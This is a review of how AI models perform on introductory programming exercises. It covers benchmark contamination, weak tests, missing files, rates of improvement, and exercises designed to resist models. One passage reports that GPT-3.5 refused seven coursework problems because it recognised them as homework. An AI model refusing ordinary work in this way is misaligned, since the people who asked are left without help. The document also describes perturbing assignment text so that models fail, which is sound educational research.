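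Researchers can check for memorisation by altering problems so that a remembered solution is less useful. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o solved 82.4% of problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions of the same problems, its score fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%. If the later problems had simply been harder, scores on the altered versions should have fallen by a similar amount, so most of the 18.6-point drop on the originals probably came from familiarity with the older problems. *Test of Time* (2025) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower on contest problems from after their training data ended, but the drop was no longer clear once another model had reworded the problems.

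Newer models show less of this pattern. *CodeFlowBench* (2025) found no decline on more recent problems for Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and *InteractBench* (2026) found no sharp drop by year for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These results are consistent with the models relying less on memory, but don't prove it. Zhang and Stadie showed mathematically that comparing scores before and after a cutoff date cannot by itself measure contamination, because other changes over time can hide or imitate its effect. In their test, four of five models did worse at forecasting later events than earlier ones, even though all the events happened after the models' training data ended.

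### Wrong programs that pass

Scores can also be too high because the tests miss errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding out how often this happened on HumanEval, which averaged 9.6 tests per problem.

For each problem, ChatGPT read a correct solution and suggested about 30 difficult inputs. Software then made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discarded any inputs that the problem did not allow. The correct solution supplied the expected outputs. This raised the average to 764 tests per problem.

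One problem asks for the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer was wrong in a way that this simplified version shows:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    both = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(both))
```

The second line sorts the values, but the last line puts them into a Python set, which doesn't keep them in order. On the original test inputs, the values happened to come out sorted, so the program passed. EvalPlus added a test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. The answer should be `[1, 6, 8]`, but the program typically returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

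With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. GPT-4 went from 145 solved problems to 125, so about one in seven of its programs that had passed was wrong. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected December 31, and no original test revealed this.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. When the researchers picked about 11 tests per problem so that every branch of the reference solution ran, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Tests picked to catch small planted faults, similar to the method Challen and Nordick use for their autograders, lowered the score to 82.9%. With about 14 tests picked to catch wrong programs that other models had written, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, close to its result with all 764 tests. Collecting real wrong answers, from students or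 chatbots, may therefore be a good way for a teacher to build stronger tests.

The published success rates for CS1 exercises probably overstate how many programs were fully correct, because courses rarely test as thoroughly as EvalPlus and some of GitHub Copilot's faulty programs also passed on CodeCheck. But when a course's own tests are weak, a faulty program that passes them gets full marks whether a student or a model wrote it.

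### FalconCode and its missing files

Faults in the test material can also make scores too low. The clearest case is FalconCode, a collection of exercises from programming courses at the United States Air Force Academy, with more than 1.5 million programs by over 2,000 students. Prather and colleagues removed duplicates from its 661 problems, gave the remaining 385 to GPT-4, and ran the course's tests on the answers.

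GPT-4 scored 45.4%, although the same model earned about 97% of the marks on the Auckland exams. It did worse on exercises of one to three lines (40.0%) than on those of 10 to 50 lines (51.4%), and it scored zero on the nine larger projects. The researchers therefore examined all 227 problems on which it had lost marks.

| Reason for losing marks | Problems |
|---|---|
| Data file missing | 66 |
| Starter code missing | 65 |
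| Instructions missing | 9 |
| Tests missing or incorrect | 9 |
| Program had an unexpected structure | 25 |
| Program used an unexpected library | 3 |
| Program was wrong | 50 |

In 149 of the 227 cases, the material was at fault. In one exercise, for example, students had to print each item in a list of animals supplied in a starter file. The collection didn't include that file, so GPT-4 never got the list. The PDF files containing the instructions for all nine projects were also missing, which explains the zeros.

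On the other 236 problems, GPT-4 scored 74.1%. Prather and colleagues also excused the 28 programs with an unexpected structure or library, which raised the score to 86.8%. Typically, GPT-4 had written a function that returned a value, but the tests required a program that asked the user for input and printed the result.

Whether to excuse such programs depends on what the score is for. The 86.8% figure better indicates whether GPT-4 could solve the problem, because its method may have been right and the program would need only a small change. The 74.1% figure is the better guide for a student who submits the first answer unchanged, because the autograder would reject these programs.

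The researchers estimated that GPT-4 had produced a truly incorrect solution in fewer than 5% of cases. Many of the 50 wrong programs had superficial faults, such as not rounding to one decimal place as the example in the question did. The researchers expected a more explicit prompt to fix these faults but did not test one, so the 5% figure is a guess, unlike the measured 86.8%.

The results are also slightly biased in GPT-4's favor, because the researchers looked for faulty material only where GPT-4 had lost marks. If weak tests had accepted a wrong program, the researchers would not have noticed, and the problem would have stayed in the set and counted as a success.

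### "Introductory" problems from contest sites

Prather and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 974 of the APPS problems labeled "introductory", none of which came with starter code. With one try at each problem and a temperature of 0, GPT-4 solved 62.9% by strict accuracy and had a test-case average of 72.2%.

This score is weak evidence of performance in CS1, because "introductory" here means easy for people who enter programming contests. The problems come from coding websites, mostly ones that run such contests. An experienced instructor read a sample of 200 APPS problems of all levels and would not have used many of them in any course. Some required handling rounding errors in decimal arithmetic, or numbers too large for a normal integer type. Others required search methods fast enough for very long inputs.

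Formatting caused failures here too. In a first run, many answers failed because GPT-4 had written a function instead of a complete program, so the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. They also corrected the output comparison, which had rejected some correct outputs because their lines ended with different invisible characters from those in the expected output.

APPS problems and their solutions have also been public for years, and Prather and colleagues thought it very likely that recent models had trained on some of them. The 62.9% could therefore understate how well GPT-4 solves CS1 exercises and overstate how well it solves unfamiliar contest problems.

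### Comparing one model with the next

Even allowing for these errors, a model like GPT-4 can solve most CS1 exercises. GPT-4 did so on private exam questions, where it could not simply have recalled published answers, and the most striking low score, on FalconCode, came mainly from missing files. The errors do change the exact percentage, often by ten points or more.

Weak tests inflate every model's score, so they tend to leave large differences between models in place. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 15.2 points on the original HumanEval tests and by 12.8 after Liu and colleagues added more. Small differences are less reliable, as two open models that scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it when the new ones were included.

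Missing files and faulty tests limit the score a model can reach. If the 149 faulty FalconCode problems were unsolvable as given, a perfect model could have scored only about 61% on the full set. That is 16 points above GPT-4's score, whereas the gap on the 236 usable problems was 26 points. The published results for GPT-3.5 contain a further error. It scored 29.3% on the full set and supposedly 51.4% on the usable problems, but even if it had earned all its points on those 236 problems, it could have scored only about 48% on them. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on the usable problems was therefore larger than published.

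Contamination is harder to correct for because it does not affect all models equally. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent data, which may include a test that was missing from its predecessor's data, so part of its higher score could come from memorised answers. The comparison between Codex and GPT-4 on the Auckland exams largely avoids this problem because the questions were still private when both models were tested. A rerun would not avoid it if it used a model trained after the questions were released in 2023.

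## How fast was the improvement, and can it be given as a rate?

Scores measure how fast models improved only if every model answered the same questions under the same marking rules. Codex scored 78% on the Auckland exams in 2021, and GPT-4 scored 45% in 2023 on the FalconCode exercises, many of which had missing files. Comparing those two results by date would wrongly suggest that models had become worse at programming.

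Few studies of CS1 exercises meet that condition for more than two models. Savelka and colleagues came close when they gave the same 107 multiple-choice questions from the Python Essentials 1 tests to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they worded the prompt differently for GPT-4, a chat model.

### Points, errors and odds

GPT-3 answered 29.9% of those questions correctly, GPT-3.5 56.1% and GPT-4 85.0%. The two gains are nearly equal in percentage points, at 26.2 and 28.9, but GPT-4's successor could gain at most 15 more. Percentage points also don't show how much harder the last few can be to gain. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them.

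The error rate fell from 70.1% for GPT-3 to 43.9% for GPT-3.5 and 15.0% for GPT-4. The first drop was 37% and the second was 66%, so by this measure progress sped up a lot. But error rates are misleading when a model gets most exercises wrong. A model that goes from 1% to 10% correct solves ten times as many exercises, but its error rate only falls from 99% to 90%.

Log-odds are symmetric around a score of 50%. If p is the share of correct answers, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% gives zero, and lower scores give negative numbers.

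| Model | Score | Error rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 29.9% | 70.1% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% | 43.9% | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.67 | 1.73 |

Some evidence suggests that the log-odds scale suits programming tests. Chen and colleagues plotted the scores of different-sized versions of Codex against the logarithm of their size, and the points followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that becomes a straight line when the scores are converted to log-odds.

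The log-odds rose by 1.10 from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and by 1.49 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The second gain is larger by about 0.4, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.5, assuming the three scores are independent, so 107 questions are too few to establish that the improvement accelerated. On all 530 multiple-choice questions from the three Python courses, both gains are about 1.1.

Guessing also affects the comparison. If every question had four options and one right answer, random guessing would score 25% on average, and GPT-3 did barely better than that. The usual correction for guessing puts the share of questions each model could answer without guessing at 7% for GPT-3, 41% for GPT-3.5 and 80% for GPT-4. The gains in log-odds are then 2.3 for the first step and 1.7 for the second, so progress seems to slow down. These figures are only illustrative because the real questions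 vary in their number of options, but they show that the apparent acceleration can easily disappear when scores are corrected for guessing.

### Which date to give GPT-3

Calculating a rate also requires the models' release dates. Savelka and colleagues tested text-davinci-001, a later version of the GPT-3 that OpenAI opened to outside programmers in June 2020. This version was one of the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and made its default in January 2022. The GPT-3.5 in the study came out in late November 2022, and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023.

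| Period | Months | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) to GPT-3.5 | 29.5 | 11 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3 (January 2022) to GPT-3.5 | 10 | 31 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 3.5 | 99 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3 (June 2020) to GPT-4 | 33 | 20 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 (January 2022) to GPT-4 | 13.5 | 49 | 2.3 |

The overall rate is about two and a half times as high when measured from January 2022 as when measured from 2020. The 2022 date is correct for the model that took the tests. But the original GPT-3 could hardly have scored much lower, since even the later version scored close to chance. So 20 points a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast OpenAI's models improved after 2020.

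Calculated from the release dates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the rate is an absurd 99 points a year on a 100-point scale. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released this version of GPT-3.5. Release dates depend on how long the company spent testing and preparing each model, so a rate based on two releases a few months apart means very little.

### HumanEval, a longer series

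More models have a published score on HumanEval, the set of short problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. An instructor judged 162 of its 164 problems suitable for an introductory course.

Each problem consists of the first line of a function and a description, often with examples. One of the easiest is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and 90% of Codex's programs for it were correct. Another is to sum the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero, so `[5, 8, 7, 1]` should give 5 + 7 = 12. Codex got this right 17% of the time. A third problem includes a function that scrambles a string by rotating each group of three characters. The task is to write the function that unscrambles it, and only 0.5% of Codex's programs worked.

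GPT-3 solved none of the problems. The log-odds of a zero score is minus infinity, so a series in log-odds has to start with Codex. OpenAI and Anthropic published the later scores in this table when they released the models.

| Model | Date | First-try score | Error rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | July 2021 | 28.8% | 71.2% | −0.91 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 1.73 |
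| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 90.2% | 9.8% | 2.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 2.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 2.70 |

The score rose by 23 points a year from Codex to GPT-4, and by 17 points a year from GPT-4 to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In log-odds, however, the rate increased from 1.0 to 1.3 a year. Whether progress slowed or sped up after GPT-4 therefore depends on the scale.

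The rate also depends on which GPT-4 score is used. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the original HumanEval tests later in 2023 and measured 88.4% instead of 67.0%. With their figure, the log-odds rose by 1.8 a year up to GPT-4 and by only 0.4 a year afterwards. A different prompt or a newer version of GPT-4 might explain the gap. According to *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI tests, the format of the prompt alone can change HumanEval results by 10%. Companies chose their own prompts, so their scores are not fully comparable even when the questions are identical.

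A more basic objection to any such rate is that benchmark scores may only rank models, as Lewis (2026) argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. A higher score would then be evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better, since a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a strong argument against using HumanEval to measure the speed of AI progress in general. It has less force for a teacher who wants to know how many exercises a chatbot will get wrong, because halving the error rate halves the number of wrong answers.

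The pace of progress also differs across other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which had little early data. Epoch AI points out that software can easily check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes such tasks convenient for training. Software can easily check CS1 exercises too, so models may have improved faster at them than at work that only a person can judge.

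### When the scores reach the top

Anthropic still reported a HumanEval score for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. When it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it omitted HumanEval and reported results on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source software projects. By then HumanEval had little left to measure. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only about ten of the 164 problems, and its gain of 1.7 points over the June version amounts to about three problems. On a test of that size, a score near 92% has a standard error of about two points, even before allowing for weak tests and leaked solutions.

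Academic researchers were slower to drop the benchmark. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses HumanEval, but alongside other collections of problems and a version of it with hundreds of extra tests per problem.

A test has a ceiling effect when the people or models taking it score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. On the easier quizzes in Python Essentials 1, GPT-3 answered 23 of 42 questions correctly, GPT-3.5 answered 36 and GPT-4 answered 39. On the course's harder tests, GPT-4 gave 31 more correct answers than GPT-3.5, a larger gain than GPT-3.5 had made over GPT-3, so the small gain on the quizzes does not mean that progress had almost stopped. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also scored almost the same on the Auckland exams, but not on harder problems.

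Log-odds do not give a reliable rate of improvement when models answer almost every question correctly. If one model fails one CS1 exercise in 200 and its successor fails one in 2,000, the older model has an 89% chance of a perfect score on a 23-question exam and the newer one has a 99% chance. Most of the time both would score 100%, for which the log-odds are infinite. A teacher would need thousands of questions to detect the tenfold improvement reliably, and those questions would have to contain fewer errors than the models' answers.

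The difference between those two models would hardly matter to most teachers. But CS1 scores that stay near perfect are not evidence that models have stopped improving.

### The 2025 programming contest

By September 2025, models had moved far beyond CS1. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best student team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system's first submission was correct for 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025).

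The system combined GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before, with an experimental model. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly. The experimental model solved the last one and chose which programs to submit. The models could compile and run their code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that TechRepublic reports no student team solved. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that this result would have placed it second.

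These results do not measure CS1 performance. The finalists are among the best student programmers in the world, and the problems require efficient algorithms that a first course does not teach. A model could fail all 12 problems and still solve every exercise in a CS1 course. The contest also uses new problems each year, so one result cannot give a rate of improvement, and 12 out of 12 is already the maximum score.

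### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids fixed percentages by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can do. It has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve for each model that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although it usually works several times faster than the person.

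*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about tenfold in a year.

The rate seems to be more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the doubling time stays the same.

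A scale in hours has no maximum, but METR can only measure as far as its longest tasks allow. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report added much longer tasks, but most of the human times for them are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

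The doubling time of 3.6 months does not apply to CS1 exercises. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average. They would finish most CS1 exercises in minutes, and in that range the time a person takes is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

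## Which exercises did models fail, and can teachers write ones they cannot solve?

Even models that solved nearly every CS1 exercise kept failing a few kinds, such as exact drawings made of text characters. Some teachers have therefore tried to write exercises that students can solve and models cannot. These exercises work only if students don't struggle with them too, and only until a newer model can solve them.

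### New numbers and altered wording

Teachers can change an exercise's story so that memorized answers no longer fit. This did little to stop models even in 2021, when Codex did about as well on a new version of the Rainfall problem about apples as on the published versions.

Teachers can also give each student different numbers. In the `count_passes` exercise, one student might get a pass mark of 50 and another 45. Kaltchenko and Tiwana tried this in *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026), using three homework assignments on Qiskit, a Python library for programming quantum computers. In the first assignment, an identifier determined a starting pattern of bits, which bits the program had to flip, and the order in which to read them out. Students had to run their program, submit the results in an exact file format and write short reflections. An autograder compared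 the results with a hidden reference.

The researchers gave ChatGPT one version of each assignment in 50 separate sessions, acting like a student who wanted to do as little as possible. They supplied the materials, asked for a complete solution, ran it and passed back any error message. All 150 submissions passed. They kept complete records for nine of the sessions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight of those nine programs stopped once because a drawing package was missing, but none needed a correction to its logic.

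The personalization failed because the instructions contained the rules for turning the identifier into an answer. Students needed those rules, and ChatGPT could follow them too. Similarly, changing the pass mark in `count_passes` leaves its loop unchanged. With 50 successes out of 50, ChatGPT's failure rate on each assignment is very probably below 6%, although other versions of the assignments could be harder. These assignments covered quantum programming, and there is far more public code about loops and lists, so the same defence is unlikely to work better in CS1.

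Teachers can also alter the text that students copy into a chatbot. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) cites a study in which students pasted in the whole assignment in 37% of their interactions with language models.

In *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested ten kinds of alteration on assignments from the University of Arizona. They deleted characters or whole sentences, substituted synonyms, swapped letters for lookalikes such as `à` for `a`, and replaced file and function names with random words. In one assignment, deleting five characters lowered four models' scores from 100% to 0%. To hide the deletions from students, the researchers filled the gaps with small images of the missing characters, which don't copy along with the text.

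They then had 29 students who had already taken the courses use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on three assignments each. The researchers report that the alterations together reduced the correctness of the solutions by 77%. This figure overstates what a teacher could expect. It uses only the most effective alteration for each of six assignments, and the researchers had chosen those assignments because at least one alteration had already worked well on them. The average reduction was about 15%. Using lookalike letters throughout the text had the largest effect of any single method, a 31% reduction, but 14 of the 16 students who got such a text noticed something odd. Rephrasing sentences had no effect.

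GPT-4 did somewhat better than GPT-3.5 on the altered prompts, scoring higher on 281 of the 1,113 and lower on 107. Students can also avoid some of the alterations by sending a screenshot to a model that reads images, because the screenshot shows the missing characters in their places. Salim and colleagues wrote that the alterations might work only temporarily.

### Banned features and unusual constraints

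Codex often used language features that an exercise had banned. But in 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both solved the Auckland sorting question while following its rules, so within two years that ban no longer kept models from solving it.

Adding constraints to exercises remained effective against models for longer in advanced courses. *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025) found that models did worse on advanced assignments than on introductory ones. They often recognized the right algorithm but could not adapt it to a constraint, or they used a popular shortcut instead of following the instructions. The paper suggests that teachers of advanced courses add such constraints to well-known algorithms. This is harder in CS1, where students have just learned the usual method and may not be able to work out an unusual one.

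In an experiment described in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), researchers found it hard to design problems resistant to language models, even when they used the known strategy of limiting the range of possible solutions. The problems used Dafny, a programming language that can check a proof that a program does what it should. The researchers suggest that models may be less helpful when students have to write the specification, the precise statement of what a program must do.

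### Exact names and output

Models did much worse on the unaltered Arizona assignments than on most other exercises. Salim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GitHub Copilot and three other models on 30 CS1 problems, and none of the five fully solved any of them. The models did better on problems from the next course, and GitHub Copilot averaged 51.5% on the short problems there.

Several differences may explain why the result seems to contradict the Auckland tests, in which GPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot solved at least 20 of 23 questions. The Arizona assignments specified the names of files, functions and classes, and the output had to match exactly. In 60% of the CS1 problems, some of the information was in a picture or a drawing made of text characters. GPT-3.5 also refused to answer seven problems because it recognized them as coursework. Other researchers had corrected small errors by hand for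 the Auckland exams. Those testing the Arizona assignments did not, and they note that some of the failed programs were close to correct.

GPT-4 averaged about 16% on the short CS1 problems and 13% on the long ones, compared with zero for GPT-3.5 on both, and it refused none of them. These scores are very low, so the Arizona assignments are the best evidence that ordinary homework could be too hard for the models of 2023, though it may not be too hard for a model from 2026.

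Requiring an exact answer format does little to stop language models if the instructions describe the format fully. Kaltchenko and Tiwana required answers in JSON, a text format for structured data, with exact names for every field. This helped the autograder more than it hindered ChatGPT. They point out that language models handle such formats well when given a description or an example.

### Parsons problems

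Parsons problems looked promising for two reasons. A model has to use the lines it is given and leave out any distractors, even if it would have written the program differently. Also, on many websites students solve these problems by dragging blocks, so they can't easily copy the text into a chatbot.

*Evaluating the Performance of Code Generation Models for Solving Parsons Problems* (Reeves, Sarsa and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex on problems from earlier research, given as text with several variations of the prompt. Codex put the blocks of code in the right order about half the time, much less often than it had solved ordinary code-writing exercises. Small changes to the prompt noticeably affected the results, but the choice of problem mattered more.

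According to *Multi-institutional multi-national studies of Parsons problems*, students usually find these problems easier and faster than writing code from scratch, and learn as much from them. A task that was easier for students and harder for models would have been ideal for homework.

This advantage disappeared within months. Reeves and colleagues presented their results in July 2023. In late October, Hou, Man and colleagues began testing two models that could read images, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard, for *More Robots are Coming* (2023). They took the six problems from the Codex study and showed each as it would appear on four Parsons websites, which gave 24 images. They gave each model every image five times, in a new chat each time, and counted only its first answer.

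GPT-4V solved 116 of 120 cases (96.7%), and Bard solved 83 (69.2%). Codex scored 51%, although it had received the lines as text with their indentation already in place. GPT-4V had to read the lines from the picture and work out the indentation itself.

All four of GPT-4V's failures were on the same problem, where it rewrote one of the supplied lines instead of copying it. Bard also rewrote lines. In one problem, it often changed `count = count + 1` to the equivalent `count += 1`, a difference that a student dragging the original block into place would hardly notice. But in a problem that numbered the days from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, Bard wrongly replaced `if day == 0 or day == 6` with `if day > 5`, which leaves out Sunday.

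Bard had the most trouble with exercises shown as images from a website called Epplets, which has small print, several windows and many buttons. It solved 50% of them, compared with 83% of those shown in the clearest style. GPT-4V solved every Epplets exercise.

The result for GPT-4V depended heavily on the prompt. When Hou and colleagues simply told it to solve the Parsons problem in the image, it succeeded about half the time. With a longer prompt, which explained what a Parsons problem is and that some lines might be unnecessary, it succeeded 96.7% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high for new problems, because they developed the prompt on a sample of the same images. All six problems had also appeared in published research. Still, the test clearly shows that presenting a short program as an image no longer prevented a model from reading it.

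### Pictures that have to be understood

In a screenshot of a Parsons problem, the model mainly has to read text. Other visual tasks seem to have been harder. In *Designing LLM-Resistant Programming Assignments*, McDanel and Novak (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet whole homework assignments from Nifty Assignments, a collection that computing teachers share. Assignments with visual elements were among the most difficult for all three models.

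Some diagrams have since become easy for models. Students in a large introductory Python course drew diagrams that divided a program into smaller parts, and Smith, Monisha and Vadaparty (2026), in *Drawing Your Programs*, used the drawings to prompt GPT-4.1 for code. They report that it was very successful. *Exploring Student Choice and the Use of Multimodal Generative AI* (2025) notes that models can also turn images of diagrams into code and solve visual exercises on data structures. Much of the meaning in diagrams like these is in the labels and arrows, and exact distances and angles rarely matter.

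Models do much worse when the picture itself is what the program must reproduce. Wen, Staub and Singla (2026), in *TurtleAI*, tested this with turtle graphics, in which a program draws by moving a pen, called the turtle, around the screen. One of their pictures is a flower made of 12 polygons with 12 sides each, every polygon turned 30 degrees from the last. A short program can draw it:

```
for petal in range(12):
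    for side in range(12):
        t.forward(50)
        t.left(30)
    t.left(30)
```

Two nested loops are ordinary CS1 material. The difficulty is in working out the numbers from the picture.

The researchers took 102 tasks from a website where children in grades 3 to 6 learn to program, and also redrew each task's picture by hand. The models had to write Python code that reproduced the picture. Differences in size, position and line width did not affect the marking.

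| Model | Original pictures solved | Hand-drawn pictures solved |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.2% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.3% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 15.7% | 17.6% |

Every model solved fewer than half of the original pictures, although the tasks were for children. GPT-4o most often misjudged how shapes relate to each other or missed precise details such as angles. The hand-drawn versions were harder for most models, and newer models did not always do better on them. GPT-5 solved one of the 102, while the older GPT-4o solved 13.

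Wen and colleagues generated about 738,000 training examples from an initial 10 and used them to further train Qwen2-VL, an older Qwen model. Its score on the original pictures rose from 11.8% to 35.3%, mainly because it made fewer programming errors. It misread the pictures about as often as before, and its score on the hand-drawn ones did not improve.

TurtleAI is the strongest recent evidence that a visual exercise can be hard for models, but it has two limits as a guide for teachers. The table gives results for a single answer from each model, whereas a student could run the program, see that the drawing was wrong and send back a screenshot. The OpenAI models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what a student could get from a chatbot at the end of 2026.

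### Large files, several files and material from class

In 2023, models had trouble with tasks that did not fit into one prompt. In the Practical Programming course, GPT-4 could not handle a data file longer than its prompt limit, though a student could see how to process the file by looking at a few records. When Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 some sample records and the expected output, it wrote a correct program. A student could have supplied these in a few minutes.

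*Beyond Generating Code* (2023) describes similar problems in a data visualization course. GPT-3.5 scored 75.2% on the homework and GPT-4 scored 79.7%, but they could not identify how the code files they had written depended on each other. They also could not take images as input, and one week's homework was too long for GPT-3.5.

McDanel and Novak found that the more advanced models did better when an assignment came with starter code and test cases. A teacher could withhold both, but students would then have to guess more of what the teacher wants. The models often ignored requirements, wrote code with subtle errors and had trouble with tasks that depended on a particular context.

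Coding agents remove much of the difficulty with files, because the student no longer has to choose which parts of the code to paste in. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can read all the code in a project and automate tasks on the user's computer, according to *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025).

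*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared agents with single answers from the same models on an exam in office software. The agents received the exam paper and its input documents, and had an hour for each task. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% in OpenAI's Codex agent (not the 2021 model of the same name), 32.6 percentage points higher than with single answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% in Claude Code, a gain of 16.4 points. Both remained far below the human reference score of 95.5%, and lost many marks on fine details such as exact style names, colors and chart layouts. The comparison does not show which part of the agent setup helped, because the agents could use more tools and could also run and repair their work.

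Agents can also handle research materials with many files. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave them folders of data and code from published studies and tested whether they could reproduce the main results. Claude Code fixed compatibility problems without being told to. OpenAI's agent did this less consistently and averaged 47.2% with the same prompt. Neither this study nor the office exam used CS1 homework, but an introductory project has far fewer files than most research, and its data files are usually simple.

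Some teachers base assignments on material outside models' training data, which Harvard's Bok Center recommends in *Making Assignments AI-Resilient* alongside other measures, including in-person checks. But for a programming exercise, a model doesn't need to have trained on the material if the student can upload or photograph it. Missing files lowered GPT-4's score on FalconCode, but students who lack the material for an exercise can't do it either.

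### How long does a resistant exercise last?

In 2023, Savelka and colleagues advised against "GPT-proof" tests because newer models would probably soon overcome GPT-4's weaknesses. Their advice was mainly about multiple-choice questions, but they said a similar argument could apply to programming tasks with unusually strict formatting. They were more hopeful about tasks that require outside files or tools, which they thought might reduce misuse and would also teach students to combine information from several sources.

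Most of the later evidence supports their argument. Parsons problems stopped being a serious obstacle within a few months, and banning most sorting methods did not stop the next generation of models. The exception for files and tools is now weaker. Savelka and colleagues had noted that developers could give models access to outside tools, and coding agents now have that access. Tasks that require an exact drawing remain the best counterexample, at least for the models tested in TurtleAI.

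Researchers rarely give newer models the same exercises that older models failed, which weakens this evidence. The Parsons problems are a partial exception, but the format and the prompt changed between tests. Running the Arizona assignments again with a current model would be a more direct test.

A defence may be worthwhile even if it lasts only a few terms. Changing a few words or replacing a text description with a picture takes little time, and it may force students to read the assignment and check the model's answer. One instructor quoted in *Prompting the Professoriate* (2025), a study of data science teachers, argued that students have to engage with some tasks to a certain degree just to write a useful prompt. Salim and colleagues hoped for a similar result. In their experiment, the alterations did not affect the final score when students rewrote the faulty part of the program themselves,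 but those students had at least done some programming.

Teachers can't know in advance how long models will keep failing such an exercise. Companies update their models during the term, and Salim and colleagues had to allow for differences between versions of GPT-3.5 in their study. Colorado State University's teaching center lists possible assignments in *How do I AI Proof My Assignments?* but warns that the list may soon be irrelevant.

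Exercises that models only sometimes solve also affect students unequally. GPT-4V solved about half of the Parsons problems shown as images with a plain prompt and nearly all of them with a carefully written one, while Bard did much worse even with the better prompt. Hou and colleagues point out that some students may therefore benefit far more than others. Such exercises would mostly stop students who write poor prompts or use a weaker model.

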